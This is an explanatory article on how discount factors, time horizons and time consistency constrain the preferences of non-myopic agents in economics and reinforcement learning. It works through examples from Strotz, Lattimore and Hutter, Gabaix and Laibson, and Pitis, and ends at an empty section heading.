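# What preferences non-myopic agents can have, and how discounting and time horizons constrain them

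## Rewards, discount factors and time horizons

A non-myopic agent is a human or artificial decision-maker that gives weight to what happens after its current step. Economists have studied trade-offs between present and future since the nineteenth century. Researchers also study them in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback. The basic tool in both fields is a discount function, which assigns a weight to a reward at each delay.

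Suppose an agent multiplies the value of a reward by a constant γ, its discount factor, for every step of delay. If it can choose between 1 unit of reward now and 2 units in ten steps, it values the later option at 2γ¹⁰. It is indifferent when 2γ¹⁰ = 1, which gives γ ≈ 0.933. It waits if its discount factor is higher than that and takes the single unit if it is lower.

### The agent, its rewards and its utility

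*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a loop in which the agent chooses an action at every time step and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a single number. The full sequence of actions, observations and rewards is the history. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation the agent may face.

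Most work in the field uses a simpler special case, the Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the latest observation contains everything in the history that is relevant to what happens next, and researchers call this observation a state. The opening choice is a small MDP. In the start state, the agent can "take", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or "wait", which gives no reward and leads into a corridor of ten states, the last of which gives a reward of 2. These are Markov rewards, meaning that they depend only on the latest state and action.

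Reward and utility are different things, although people often use the words loosely. A reward belongs to one time step. A utility belongs to a whole course of events, and its expected value represents what the agent prefers overall. Adding up discounted rewards is one recipe for turning the former into the latter:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Everything after the first term has a common factor of γ, and what remains inside the bracket is the same kind of sum started one step later. So the value now equals the reward now plus γ times the value at the next step. For the best policy in an MDP, this becomes the Bellman equation:

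V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × the expected V of the next state ]

We can solve the corridor example by working backwards from the last state. With γ = 0.95, the last state is worth 2, the state before it 1.9, the one before that 1.805, and so on back to the start, where waiting is worth about 1.20. This is more than the 1 the agent would get by taking the unit, so it waits. With γ = 0.9, waiting at the start is worth 0.70, so the agent takes the unit.

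The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this sum in 1937, before reinforcement learning existed, as the discounted-utility model. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) weights a person's well-being k periods ahead by (1/(1 + ρ))ᵏ, where ρ is the discount rate. This means γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so the indifferent agent above has a discount rate of about 7.2% per step. Some computer scientists call γ itself the discount rate, which can be confusing because a high γ corresponds to a low ρ.

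Samuelson doubted that the model described human psychology. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson wanted a way to measure utility and that discounting was a step towards it. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises a sum of discounted utilities. Economists adopted the model anyway, which Frederick and colleagues attribute partly to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound-interest formula.

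It can also be impossible to infer γ from an agent's choices alone. In the opening example, an agent with γ = 0.933 that values x units at x is indifferent between the two options, and so is an agent with γ = 0.871 that values x units at x², since 4 × 0.871¹⁰ is also about 1. The two agents agree on every choice between single dated payments, because squaring positive numbers never changes their ranking. Fievet concludes from a 1982 theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein that many pairs of discount rate and utility function fit the same preferences over dated outcomes, so the rate alone need not express a preference for the present. The ambiguity is smaller in reinforcement learning, because the designer usually fixes the scale of reward in advance.

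### How patient is 0.99?

The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). A stream of 1 unit per step forever is therefore worth 10 to an agent with γ = 0.9 and 100 to an agent with γ = 0.99, so small differences in γ matter a lot when γ is near 1. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen small share of the remaining weight. The table uses a share of 1%.

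| γ | Sum of weights | Effective horizon (99% of weight) | Value now of 2 units in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 step | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 steps | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 steps | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 steps | 1.81 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 steps | 1.98 |

These figures mean little without the length of a step, so comparing the discount factors of two systems requires comparing their steps too. A factor of γ = 0.99 puts a total weight of 100 steps on the future, which is ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and 100 days for a system that acts once a day. Samuelson's original version avoids the problem by working in continuous time, with a weight of e^(−πt) on utility at time t, where π is a rate per second or per year. An agent with steps of length Δ then has γ = e^(−πΔ). Dividing each step in the opening example into ten raises the factor at which the agent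 is indifferent from 0.933 to 0.993, but does not change its preferences about clock time.

Discounting is one of several ways to bound an agent's concern for the future. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it alongside tasks that last a fixed number of steps, tasks that end when the agent reaches a terminal state (episodic tasks), and tasks in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Unlike geometric discounting, a fixed number of steps can make the best action depend on the time left as well as on the state. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the example of a basketball player, for whom a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds.

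### Four reasons to discount

An agent may care less about later events. Frederick and colleagues call this "time preference", a term they reserve for a preference for immediate over delayed utility. They use "time discounting" for any reason to give a future consequence less weight. The distinction matters because the three other common reasons for using a γ below 1 have nothing to do with when the agent wants good things to happen.

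A discount factor can represent the chance that the run ends. Suppose an agent has no time preference but faces a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that something outside its control ends the run. The chance that it is still running after t steps is γᵗ, so its expected undiscounted total reward exactly equals the sum of rewards discounted by γ. In the opening example, a 6.7% risk per step leaves an even chance of surviving ten steps, so a reward of 2 at that point has an expected value of 1. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of a robot that someone switches off and an engine that fails, but they warn that a constant γ may misdescribe the risk when the ending depends on the state or on the agent's own actions.

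John Rae, the Scottish economist who began the study of this subject in 1834, had noticed the same effect in people. He thought people in safe trades and healthy countries were thrifty, and that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals". If he was right that danger causes the difference, a sailor who spends his pay at once may be no less patient than a clerk. The sailor would start to save if he moved to a safe job, whereas someone with a real preference for the present would keep spending.

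Besides the risk of ending, an agent may be uncertain because a promised reward could fail to arrive or because its model of the world gets worse with distance. Strictly, this uncertainty belongs in the probabilities, and an agent that also discounts a distant reward for being uncertain counts the same doubt twice. But uncertainty can also change the shape of the discount function. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers an agent that knows the risk of ending is constant but does not know how large it is. Averaging the survival curve e^(−λt) over a gamma distribution of beliefs about the risk λ gives a weight of (β/(β + t))^α, where α and β are the distribution's shape and rate parameters. With α = 1 this is the hyperbolic discount function, 1/(1 + t/β). Its rate of discounting falls with distance because a run that has already lasted a long time probably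 has a low risk of ending. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows more generally that an MDP with a given distribution of risk and an MDP with the matching discount function assign the same value to every policy, so an observer cannot tell the two apart from the agent's valuations alone.

The last reason for discounting, and probably the most common in practice, is mathematical convenience. Without discounting, 1 unit per step forever and 2 units per step forever both add up to infinity, so we can't rank them by their sums. With γ = 0.9 they are worth 10 and 20. Discounting also makes the Bellman equation easy to solve by iteration. We can start with any guess at the values and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After 100 rounds, the bound on the remaining error is under 0.003%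 of the original error at γ = 0.9, but still 37% at γ = 0.99. This is one reason engineers are tempted to choose a lower discount factor than the task calls for.

Dewanto and Gallagher call such a factor artificial because it is part of the solution method, not the problem. It can be harmless. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that in any finite MDP some policy is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. In the corridor the threshold is 0.933, so agents with γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.999 behave identically. Below the threshold, a factor chosen to make the algorithm converge changes what the agent does.

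*Event-Driven Models* (2019) argues, against standard usage, that putting γ into the definition of the problem at all confuses what one wants with how to get it, like deciding that one never wanted to visit Honolulu because it is far away. It treats discounting as a strategy for coping with uncertainty, and says that applying it from the start of a life would make the beginning matter much more than the end, "which makes little sense". This objection is fair when γ stands in for risk, doubt or convenience, but weaker when an agent really does care less about later events. Such an agent's preferences may look odd, but that doesn't make them inconsistent, and establishing what consistency requires takes a separate argument.

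### What consistency alone requires

The standard answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, and it has four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- Its preferences never run in a circle (transitivity).
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B (continuity).
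- Its preference between two lotteries stays the same when one mixes both, in the same proportion, with a third (independence).

If all four hold, one can assign a number to every outcome such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers are the agent's utility function, which is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

An outcome here can be anything, including a whole history, and none of the conditions involve time. Consider an agent that wants a bell to ring exactly once in two steps. It assigns utility 1 to a single ring at either step, and 0 to silence or two rings. If it ranks lotteries by expected utility, it meets every condition of the theorem. But its utility can't be written as a sum of separate values for the two steps, because each ring would have to add 1, which would make two rings worth 2. A designer could fix this by making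 the state record the current step and whether the bell has already rung, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent's model contains such a state.

The independence condition does not imply that utility adds up over time, as Frederick and colleagues explain. In the theorem, independence concerns outcomes that exclude one another, so what would have happened had a coin landed the other way should not affect the worth of what did happen. The discounted-utility model needs independence between events at different times, all of which happen. But whether somebody wants Italian food tonight can reasonably depend on whether they had it last night, and Samuelson conceded as much about wine and milk. The model also rules out preferring a steady life to a turbulent one with the same discounted total.

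An agent that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions may prefer its rewards early or late, care about a single date, or want a particular pattern. To express its preferences as a discounted sum, one must also assume that value adds up across steps, that the weights shrink by a constant factor, and that each reward depends only on the latest state and action. A constant factor is attractive because it makes the agent time-consistent, meaning that a plan that is best now stays best later unless the agent learns something unexpected. If γ is exactly 1, there is no discounting and the sums can again be infinite. All these restrictions on a non-myopic agent's preferences come from added assumptions, and one can ask whether each is worth accepting.

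### Predicting far and caring far

At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, call such an agent myopic and describe agents as more farsighted as γ approaches 1. Writers on AI alignment often use "myopic" more loosely. LessWrong, a forum for such discussions, describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query or task and does not try to influence later outcomes. An agent can be myopic in this looser sense without being myopic in the first. For example, a chess program that gives weight to winning the current game and none to the next may sacrifice a queen for an advantage twenty moves later. It is myopic across games but not across the moves within a game. Each game is an episode, the stretch of play over which training adds up reward.

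Neither usage describes how well an agent can predict the future. An agent with γ = 0 would choose by the next reward alone even if it could perfectly simulate the next thousand steps. Agents that value distant rewards without predicting the events that lead to them are common in practice. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, doesn't model the world or predict sequences of events. It learns an estimate of each action's long-run value and picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent calculates only one step ahead when it chooses, but the estimates already include distant rewards through the Bellman equation, so it can give weight to events hundreds of steps away without forecasting them.

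How far ahead an agent cares about rewards limits the value of planning by forecasting. Leike proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and discount weights that sum to 1, an agent can plan only as far as its effective horizon, beyond which at most a chosen share of the weight remains, and lose no more than that share of value. An agent with γ = 0.9 loses at most 1% by planning 44 steps ahead, but an agent with γ = 0.999 that stops there ignores about 96% of the weight.

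This makes short-sighted behaviour hard to interpret. If an agent takes the 1 unit instead of the 2, its discount factor may be below 0.933, or its forecasts may stop at the ninth step. Extending the forecasts by a step would change the choice only in the second case.

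## An agent that keeps postponing, and which discount functions keep plans stable

A constant discount factor keeps an agent's plans stable. Without that stability, an agent can miss all the reward available to it, even in a simple environment with no risk and no adversary. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of an agent that can stop once, at any step. Stopping at step t gives a reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2), which is 1/2 at step 0, 2/3 at step 1 and 3/4 at step 2, and keeps rising towards 1. Every other reward is zero.

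Suppose the agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to anything later. At step 0 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and plans to wait one step and then stop. At step 1 its window has moved to include step 2. Since 3/4 is more than 2/3, it waits again. It does the same at every later step and never earns anything, although it makes no mistake about the payoffs and always takes the first step of the plan that is best by its current weights. A wider window doesn't help, because an agent that looks 100 steps ahead always plans to stop at the last step of its window, and that step moves one step later each time. An agent that counts only the current step does better than either, because it stops at once and gets 1/2.

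An agent with geometric discounting and γ = 0.9 behaves differently. The table shows the value it assigns to each stopping time and how these values change as it waits.

| Seen from | Stop at 0 | Stop at 1 | Stop at 2 | Stop at 3 | Stop at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6075 | 0.583 | 0.547 |
| Step 1 | – | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.648 | 0.608 |
| Step 2 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.675 |

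At step 0 the agent plans to stop at step 2. Each row is the row above divided by 0.9, so the ranking of stopping times never changes, and the agent stops at step 2 as planned and gets 3/4. More patient agents wait longer, but they also stop. Waiting one more step is worthwhile only if γ is greater than 1 − 1/(t + 2)², so an agent with γ = 0.999 stops at step 30 and gets 31/32.

### The preference for $100 today

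People change their plans in a similar way. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow when the thirtieth day comes. Hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + κt) after t days, can produce this reversal. Take κ = 0.2 per day and suppose that the value of money is proportional to the amount:

- Today, the $100 is worth 100/(1 + 30 × 0.2) = 14.29 and the $110 is worth 110/(1 + 31 × 0.2) = 15.28.
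- On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/1.2 = 91.67.

The agent values the two payments equally on day 25 and prefers the smaller one after that. The extra day of waiting reduces a payment's value by 17% when that day starts now but by only 3% when it starts in a month, because the hyperbola is steeper near the present.

Any κ above 0.1 gives this reversal. But even κ = 0.1 makes $100 in a month worth only $25 today, which seems far too steep for most people. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting avoids this problem by multiplying everything that isn't immediate by a constant β and then discounting geometrically. In *Function-coherent gambles*, Wheeler (2025) gives the example of a household with β = 0.7 and a monthly discount factor of 0.95. It prefers $100 now to $120 next month, which is worth $79.80 to it now. But it prefers $120 in 13 months to $100 in 12, because β reduces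 both payments by the same factor and only the 5% monthly discount separates them. For the choice between $100 and $110, a β of 0.9 would be enough to produce the reversal, with hardly any discounting of later days.

The reversal is good evidence against geometric discounting but weaker evidence for a hyperbolic curve. *A General Theory of Time Preferences* (Ok and Masatlioglu, 2003) describes a rival explanation by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which people ignore the dates when they seem similar and compare only the amounts. Thirty and 31 days seem similar, but today and tomorrow don't. Someone who chooses this way may prefer $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. These preferences form a cycle, so no discount function can represent them.

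### When later weights are a rescaling of earlier ones

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem covers any agent that weights rewards by date, including one that changes its weights as it gets older. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that the agent, at step k, puts on a reward at step t. The theorem is that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive constant cₖ such that

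dₖ(t) = cₖ × d₀(t) for every step t from k onwards.

One direction of the proof is easy. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant multiplies the value of every plan by that constant, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

For the other direction, suppose the agent can choose only between a reward r₁ at step t₁ and a reward r₂ at step t₂. We can set the rewards so that the agent is indifferent under its original weights. If the ratio between the two weights is different at step k, we can slightly increase the reward whose relative weight will fall. The agent then strictly prefers that reward at first but reverses its preference at step k. A consistent agent must therefore keep the same ratio between its weights on t₁ and t₂. This holds for every pair of steps, so its weights at step k must equal its original weights multiplied by a single constant.

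The person with κ = 0.2 fails this test. The ratio of the weight on day 30 to the weight on day 31 is 7.2/7, or about 1.03, when the person looks ahead from today, and 1.2 on day 30. The person will therefore reverse their preference if the later payment is between 3% and 20% larger than the earlier one, and $110 is 10% larger than $100.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) had already proved the most famous special case, in continuous time. Suppose the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, with w(0) = 1 for an immediate reward. One step later, every delay is one step shorter, so the theorem requires w(n − 1) = c × w(n) for every n, where c is constant. Each weight is therefore the previous one times γ = 1/c, so the weights are 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on. This is geometric discounting. As Strotz put it, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 has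 to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

Giving every delay the same weight also keeps plans stable, since this is geometric discounting with γ = 1. Adding two geometric functions with different discount factors can make plans unstable, so an agent that discounts two aims at different rates may change its plans even if each aim alone would give it stable ones.

### Fixed dates and moving windows

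Strotz's result applies to weights that depend on delay, which he distinguished from weights that depend on the calendar date. Someone may look forward to drinking champagne on September 26 because it is their birthday, and that reason stays equally strong as the date approaches. An agent can assign any weights to dates, and its plans will be stable as long as those weights don't change.

This is why plans stay stable with a fixed end date but not with a moving window. Suppose the agent in the stopping problem cares equally about every step up to step 9 and about nothing after that. It plans to stop at step 9. When it gets there, no later step counts, so it stops and gets 10/11. At each step, the agent with a moving window begins to give weight to a step that had none before, and no rescaling can turn a weight of zero into a positive one. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision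 Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime to keep them consistent. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, the drawback is that somebody must know the lifetime in advance.

Moving windows are nevertheless common. For example, a game-playing program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead has one. Lattimore and Hutter think such programs rarely have serious problems, presumably because few games reward postponement the way their example does.

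Even hyperbolic weights keep plans stable if the agent measures time from a fixed date. If the person with κ = 0.2 kept the weights 1/(1 + 0.2t), with t always counted from the original day 0, the ratio between days 30 and 31 would stay at 1.03 and they would wait for the $110. An agent that faces a constant but unknown risk of ending has a good reason to hold such weights. As before, its weights may start as β/(β + t), where β describes its beliefs about the risk. Once it has survived to time k, Bayes' rule changes the weight to (β + k)/(β + t). This is the original weight multiplied by (β + k)/β, as the theorem requires. The agent becomes more patient with age and never abandons a plan. Its preferences reverse only if it returns to β/(β + t) at every step, with t counted from the present, and so ignores the evidence from its own survival.

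### What a small inconsistency can cost

A computer rounds its numbers, so even an agent designed to discount geometrically may be slightly inconsistent in practice. Lattimore and Hutter bound the damage for rewards between 0 and 1. They define regret as the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent actually does, both measured by the weights it had at the start. Let D(j, k) be the total absolute difference between the weights that it uses at steps j and k, added up over all steps from the later of the two onwards. Then the regret is at most

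ε + D(0, t) + D(0, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(t − 1, t),

where t is the step at which the best plan has no more than ε of value left to earn. If t is 99 and each of these differences is 0.0001, the regret is at most ε + 0.01, so rounding errors do little harm. For the agent with a two-step window, each successive difference is 1, and the bound allows it to lose everything.

The regret bound guarantees little when the total value at stake is also small. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that ignores the immediate reward and puts a tiny weight δ on each later one up to a final date. At every step, it prefers to start collecting at the next one, when the rewards are slightly better. Its regret is close to the bound, and in a run of about 100 steps it gets only about 1% of the value it could have had.

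Lattimore and Hutter also conclude that cutting off a time-consistent discount function does little harm if the cut-off is far enough away. In the stopping problem, even a two-step cut-off is harmless when γ = 0.9. At step 2 the agent compares 0.75 for stopping now with 0.72 for stopping at the next step, so it stops, just as it would without the cut-off. The original agent postponed forever because its window moved and it did not discount within it.

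### An agent that foresees its own changes

So far, the inconsistent agents have planned as if they would keep to their plans. Strotz identified two strategies for someone who foresees that they won't. The first is to commit in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. The person with κ = 0.2 values the larger payment at $15.28 today and the smaller one at $14.29, so they would pay up to 99 cents now to remove the option of taking $100 on day 30. The second strategy, for someone who can't commit, is to choose the best plan among those they will actually follow.

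Lattimore and Hutter make the second strategy precise by treating the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. Each player chooses one action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by its own weights. In their example, the first player has weights of 2, 1 and 2 on the rewards at three successive steps. It can end the game at once with a reward of 4, which it values at 8. Or it can take a reward of 1 and let the second player choose between two continuations:

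- A reward of 3 at the second step and nothing afterwards. This makes the whole sequence worth 2 + 3 = 5 to the first player.
- A reward of 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. This makes it worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 to the first player.

The second player has weights of 3 and 1 on the last two steps, so it values the two continuations at 9 and 6 and chooses the first. An agent that doesn't foresee this choice continues, hoping for 9, and gets 5. One that foresees it ends the game at once and gets 8, though it would get 9 if it could bind its later self.

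Reasoning backwards like this leads to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player can improve on by changing only its own action, whatever has happened before. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists if the agent has finitely many actions and observations and the value remaining in the far future shrinks to zero. They do this by ending the environment at later and later dates, solving each finite version backwards and showing that some of the solutions converge.

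In the stopping problem, the agent with a two-step window has exactly two equilibria. It would either stop at every even-numbered step and wait at every odd-numbered one, or do the reverse. Each player waits if the next player is going to stop, because the next payoff is higher, and stops if the next player is going to wait, because waiting would then bring nothing within its window. The first equilibrium gives 1/2 and the second gives 2/3, so both are much better than postponing forever. The first player would choose the second equilibrium, but in general an agent may have several equilibria with different values and no obvious way to coordinate on one. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent weights.

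An equilibrium agent can also behave in ways that no fixed discount function reproduces. In the three-step example, if the tempting reward at the second step falls from 3 to 1, the second player takes the patient continuation, so the first player continues instead of ending the game. An agent that maximised a single discounted sum would never switch from ending the game to continuing because a later option got worse.

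The equilibrium approach also requires the agent to know exactly how its weights will change. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) applies this approach to an agent that discounts geometrically at every moment but with a factor that changes over time, like a young person who has watched older people and expects to discount differently in middle age. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) simulates agents with hyperbolic and other discount functions.

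### Does rationality require geometric discounting?

The usual argument for geometric discounting is that others can exploit anyone who discounts differently. Suppose the person with κ = 0.2 owns a claim to $100 on day 30. Today, a trader offers to swap it for a claim to $110 on day 31, for a fee of 50 cents, and the person accepts. On day 30, the trader offers $100 immediately in return for the new claim and a fee of $5. The person accepts again, because they prefer $95 now to a claim they value at $91.67. They end up with their original $100 minus $5.50 in fees, whereas a geometric discounter would not pay for both swaps.

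In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Callender tries to build the best version of this argument and then rejects it. He uses three conditions from the economist Yoram Halevy. Stationarity means that, at a fixed moment of choice, shifting two rewards by the same amount of time doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Consistency means that shifting only the moment of choice doesn't change the preference. Invariance means that shifting the rewards and the moment of choice together doesn't change it. Any two imply the third, and only geometric discounting satisfies all three.

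| Discounting rule | Stationarity | Invariance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric with constant γ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, counted from the present | No | Yes | No |
| Hyperbolic, counted from a fixed date | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric, with γ changing over time | Yes | No | No |

Most experiments on discounting test only stationarity, because participants answer all the questions on one day. Someone who prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, hasn't changed their mind. They may still choose to wait for the $120 after a year has passed, in which case nobody can exploit them. Callender cites a field experiment in rural Nigeria in which people answered questions on two occasions. Of the participants, 43.4% violated consistency, but only about half of these also violated stationarity, and violations of invariance were the most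 common of all. A single round of questions therefore doesn't reliably show who will abandon a plan.

Callender also doubts that being exploitable makes someone irrational. The trader has to know when the person's preference will change and at what prices, and most people never meet such a trader. A person who expected the second swap would also refuse to pay for the first. These are good objections to the argument from exploitation, but the agent in the stopping problem can lose everything without a trader. Such self-inflicted losses make a stronger case for consistency, although that case depends on how often agents face similar environments.

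Callender also objects that people change. Someone who buys a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago seems strange rather than rational. But Strotz asked whether people keep to their plans when their future desires turn out as they expected, so new information and foreseen changes of taste don't count as inconsistency. The objection works better against the demand that a person's deepest values stay the same for life. Callender accepts geometric discounting as the right standard when little changes between the plan and the action, as when someone sets an alarm in the evening to get up for work.

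The argument for invariance is that a good's position in time is arbitrary, so it shouldn't matter in itself. Callender replies that the passage of time always brings other changes, such as ageing, and that preferences that set all these changes aside would have little bearing on how real people should choose. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness arguments against temporal discounting*, defends the principle and denies that it applies only to such "pure" time preferences. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* (2021) grants that if discounting is rational at all, non-geometric discounting can be rational too, but argues that the rational standard is not to discount. Not discounting means γ = 1, which keeps plans stable but brings back the problem of infinite sums.

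Callender himself later offered a new argument for the geometric standard in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023). He derives stationarity from two premises, which he takes from the idea that a good's place in time has no importance of its own. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) takes the opposite view, that the standard function doesn't follow from rationality. Consistency alone is a weak virtue, because a geometric discounter with a very low γ can spend a fortune in a weekend while keeping to its plan.

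### A patient agent that seems impatient

All these arguments assume that we know how the agent discounts. The economists Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show how hard it can be to tell. Their agent has no time preference, but it has to estimate what future rewards will be worth. For a reward with true value u at a delay of t, it receives a noisy signal that is correct on average. The variance of the noise is σ²t, so it grows in proportion to the delay. The agent also knows that rewards of this kind have an average value of μ and a variance of σᵤ². Bayes' rule tells it to combine the two, which gives an average estimate of

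μ + D(t) × (u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ²/σᵤ².

If μ is zero, the estimate is u multiplied by a hyperbolic discount function. The agent shrinks its estimates of distant rewards because it has poor information about them. Gabaix and Laibson call this "as-if discounting". With α = 0.2 per day, rewards whose true values are 100 in 30 days and 110 in 31 days have average estimates of 14.29 and 15.28, the same values as for the hyperbolic discounter. Most such agents would choose the larger reward a month ahead, but most would choose the smaller one on day 30, when they can see it clearly but still have to guess the value of the larger one.

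Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver who sees a distant pothole. She would lose 4 by hitting it and 2 by swerving now, so she should swerve. But most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and she can't see this one clearly. With a noise variance of 9 and a prior variance of 1, her estimate of the loss is on average 1 + (4 − 1)/10 = 1.3, which is less than 2, so she stays on course. An observer who could see the pothole clearly might conclude that she cared little about the future.

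The shape of the discount curve depends on how fast forecasts get worse with delay. As-if discounting would be geometric only if the variance of the forecast noise grew exponentially with the delay, an assumption that Gabaix and Laibson find heroic. The agent can also seem to value a reward more for being distant. If μ is 1 and the reward's true value is 1/2, the agent's average estimate rises towards 1 as the reward gets further away.

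Gabaix and Laibson show how misleading this behaviour can be by imagining a "confused social scientist" who observes the agent's choices, assumes the agent knows what the rewards are worth, and estimates its discount function. They prove that the scientist will recover D(t) exactly (after scaling it to equal 1 at zero delay), even though the agent doesn't discount at all. More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error, because the wrong model predicts the agent's choices perfectly.

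Demand for commitment can also help distinguish a hyperbolic discounter from Gabaix and Laibson's agent. A hyperbolic discounter who foresees a reversal would pay to prevent it, whereas Gabaix and Laibson's agent would pay nothing, because it expects to know more later and wants to be free to change its plan. Experiments have found only weak demand for commitment, but this doesn't rule out hyperbolic discounting, because a hyperbolic discounter who fails to foresee the reversal wouldn't pay either.

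A better test is to improve the agent's forecasts and see whether it becomes more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount by 10% per second when they faced an abstract choice on a screen, but hardly at all when the same delays were part of a foraging task. A fixed preference for the present would not explain why the monkeys were so much more patient in a task they understood. Gabaix and Laibson also cite a study in which teaching older workers how delaying retirement would increase their Social Security payments raised the share still working a year later by four percentage points.

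## A cliff walk that no fixed discount factor can represent

A constant discount factor keeps an agent's plans stable, but an agent can have stable plans without one. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths. The agent can step down from the high path to the middle one, or from the middle path to the low one, but it can't climb back up. Its utility depends on its route:

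| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
| High path forever | 50 |
| Start on the middle path and step down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, stay for one step, then step down | 70 |
| Start on the high path and step down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, stay for one step, then step down twice | 60 |

These preferences do not look irrational. The agent most wants to be on the low path, and if it could never change paths, it would prefer the high path to the middle one.

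Suppose the designer tries to represent these preferences with an MDP that has one state for each path, a reward for each move and a fixed γ. The value of a route is the reward for the first move plus γ times the value of the rest. Staying on the middle path for one step and then stepping down is worth 70, and stepping down right away is worth 80, so the reward for staying on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ. Similarly, the reward for staying on the high path must be 60 − 70γ.

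With γ = 0.9, these rewards are −2 and −3. An agent that stays on one path forever gets the same reward at every step, so the discounted total is ten times that reward. The fitted model therefore assigns −20 to the middle path and −30 to the high path. The agent's utilities are 0 and 50, so the model also ranks the two paths in the wrong order.

Changing γ doesn't help, because the fitted value of the middle path exceeds that of the high path by (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ), which is 10 for every γ below 1. The designer could get the middle path right with γ = 0.875 or the high path right with γ = 0.5, but not both. A model with more states could do better, for example one that records the agent's whole route, but it would need a separate reward for every route.

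### Seven conditions on the agent's preferences

To find out whether the preferences or the model are at fault, Pitis sets out seven axioms for how a rational agent ranks "prospects". A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. Ranking completed histories would work less well, because the judge would have to decide whether to count the risk of a disaster that didn't happen. Ranking policies alone wouldn't work either, because an agent may prefer one policy in one part of the world and a different policy elsewhere. Pitis also assumes "Markov preference", which means the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the date or on what happened earlier.

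The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions from the opening section, restated for strict preferences and applied to lotteries over prospects. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between two policies that lead to the same behaviour from its current state, even if they differ in situations it will never reach.

The sixth axiom is dynamic consistency. Suppose the agent is about to take an action and will then follow one of two plans. It must rank the plans the same way just before the action and just after, when it hasn't yet seen the result. It may change its ranking once it sees the result, since that is new information. The hyperbolic discounter in the last section violates this axiom around day 25, when their preference between the two payments reverses. Someone with hyperbolic weights counted from a fixed date satisfies dynamic consistency but violates Markov preference,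 unless the state records the date.

The seventh axiom, horizon continuity, prevents the infinitely distant future from having an importance of its own. If an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, then as n grows, its utility must approach the utility of never switching. An agent with γ = 1 violates this in the stopping problem. Waiting n steps and then stopping is worth (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 1, but waiting forever is worth 0. The cliff walker satisfies the axiom. If it stays on the high path for 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps before going down to the low one, its utility is 70, 60, 55 or 52.5 respectively, and with more steps this approaches the 50 it gets from staying forever.

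### Where a varying discount factor comes from

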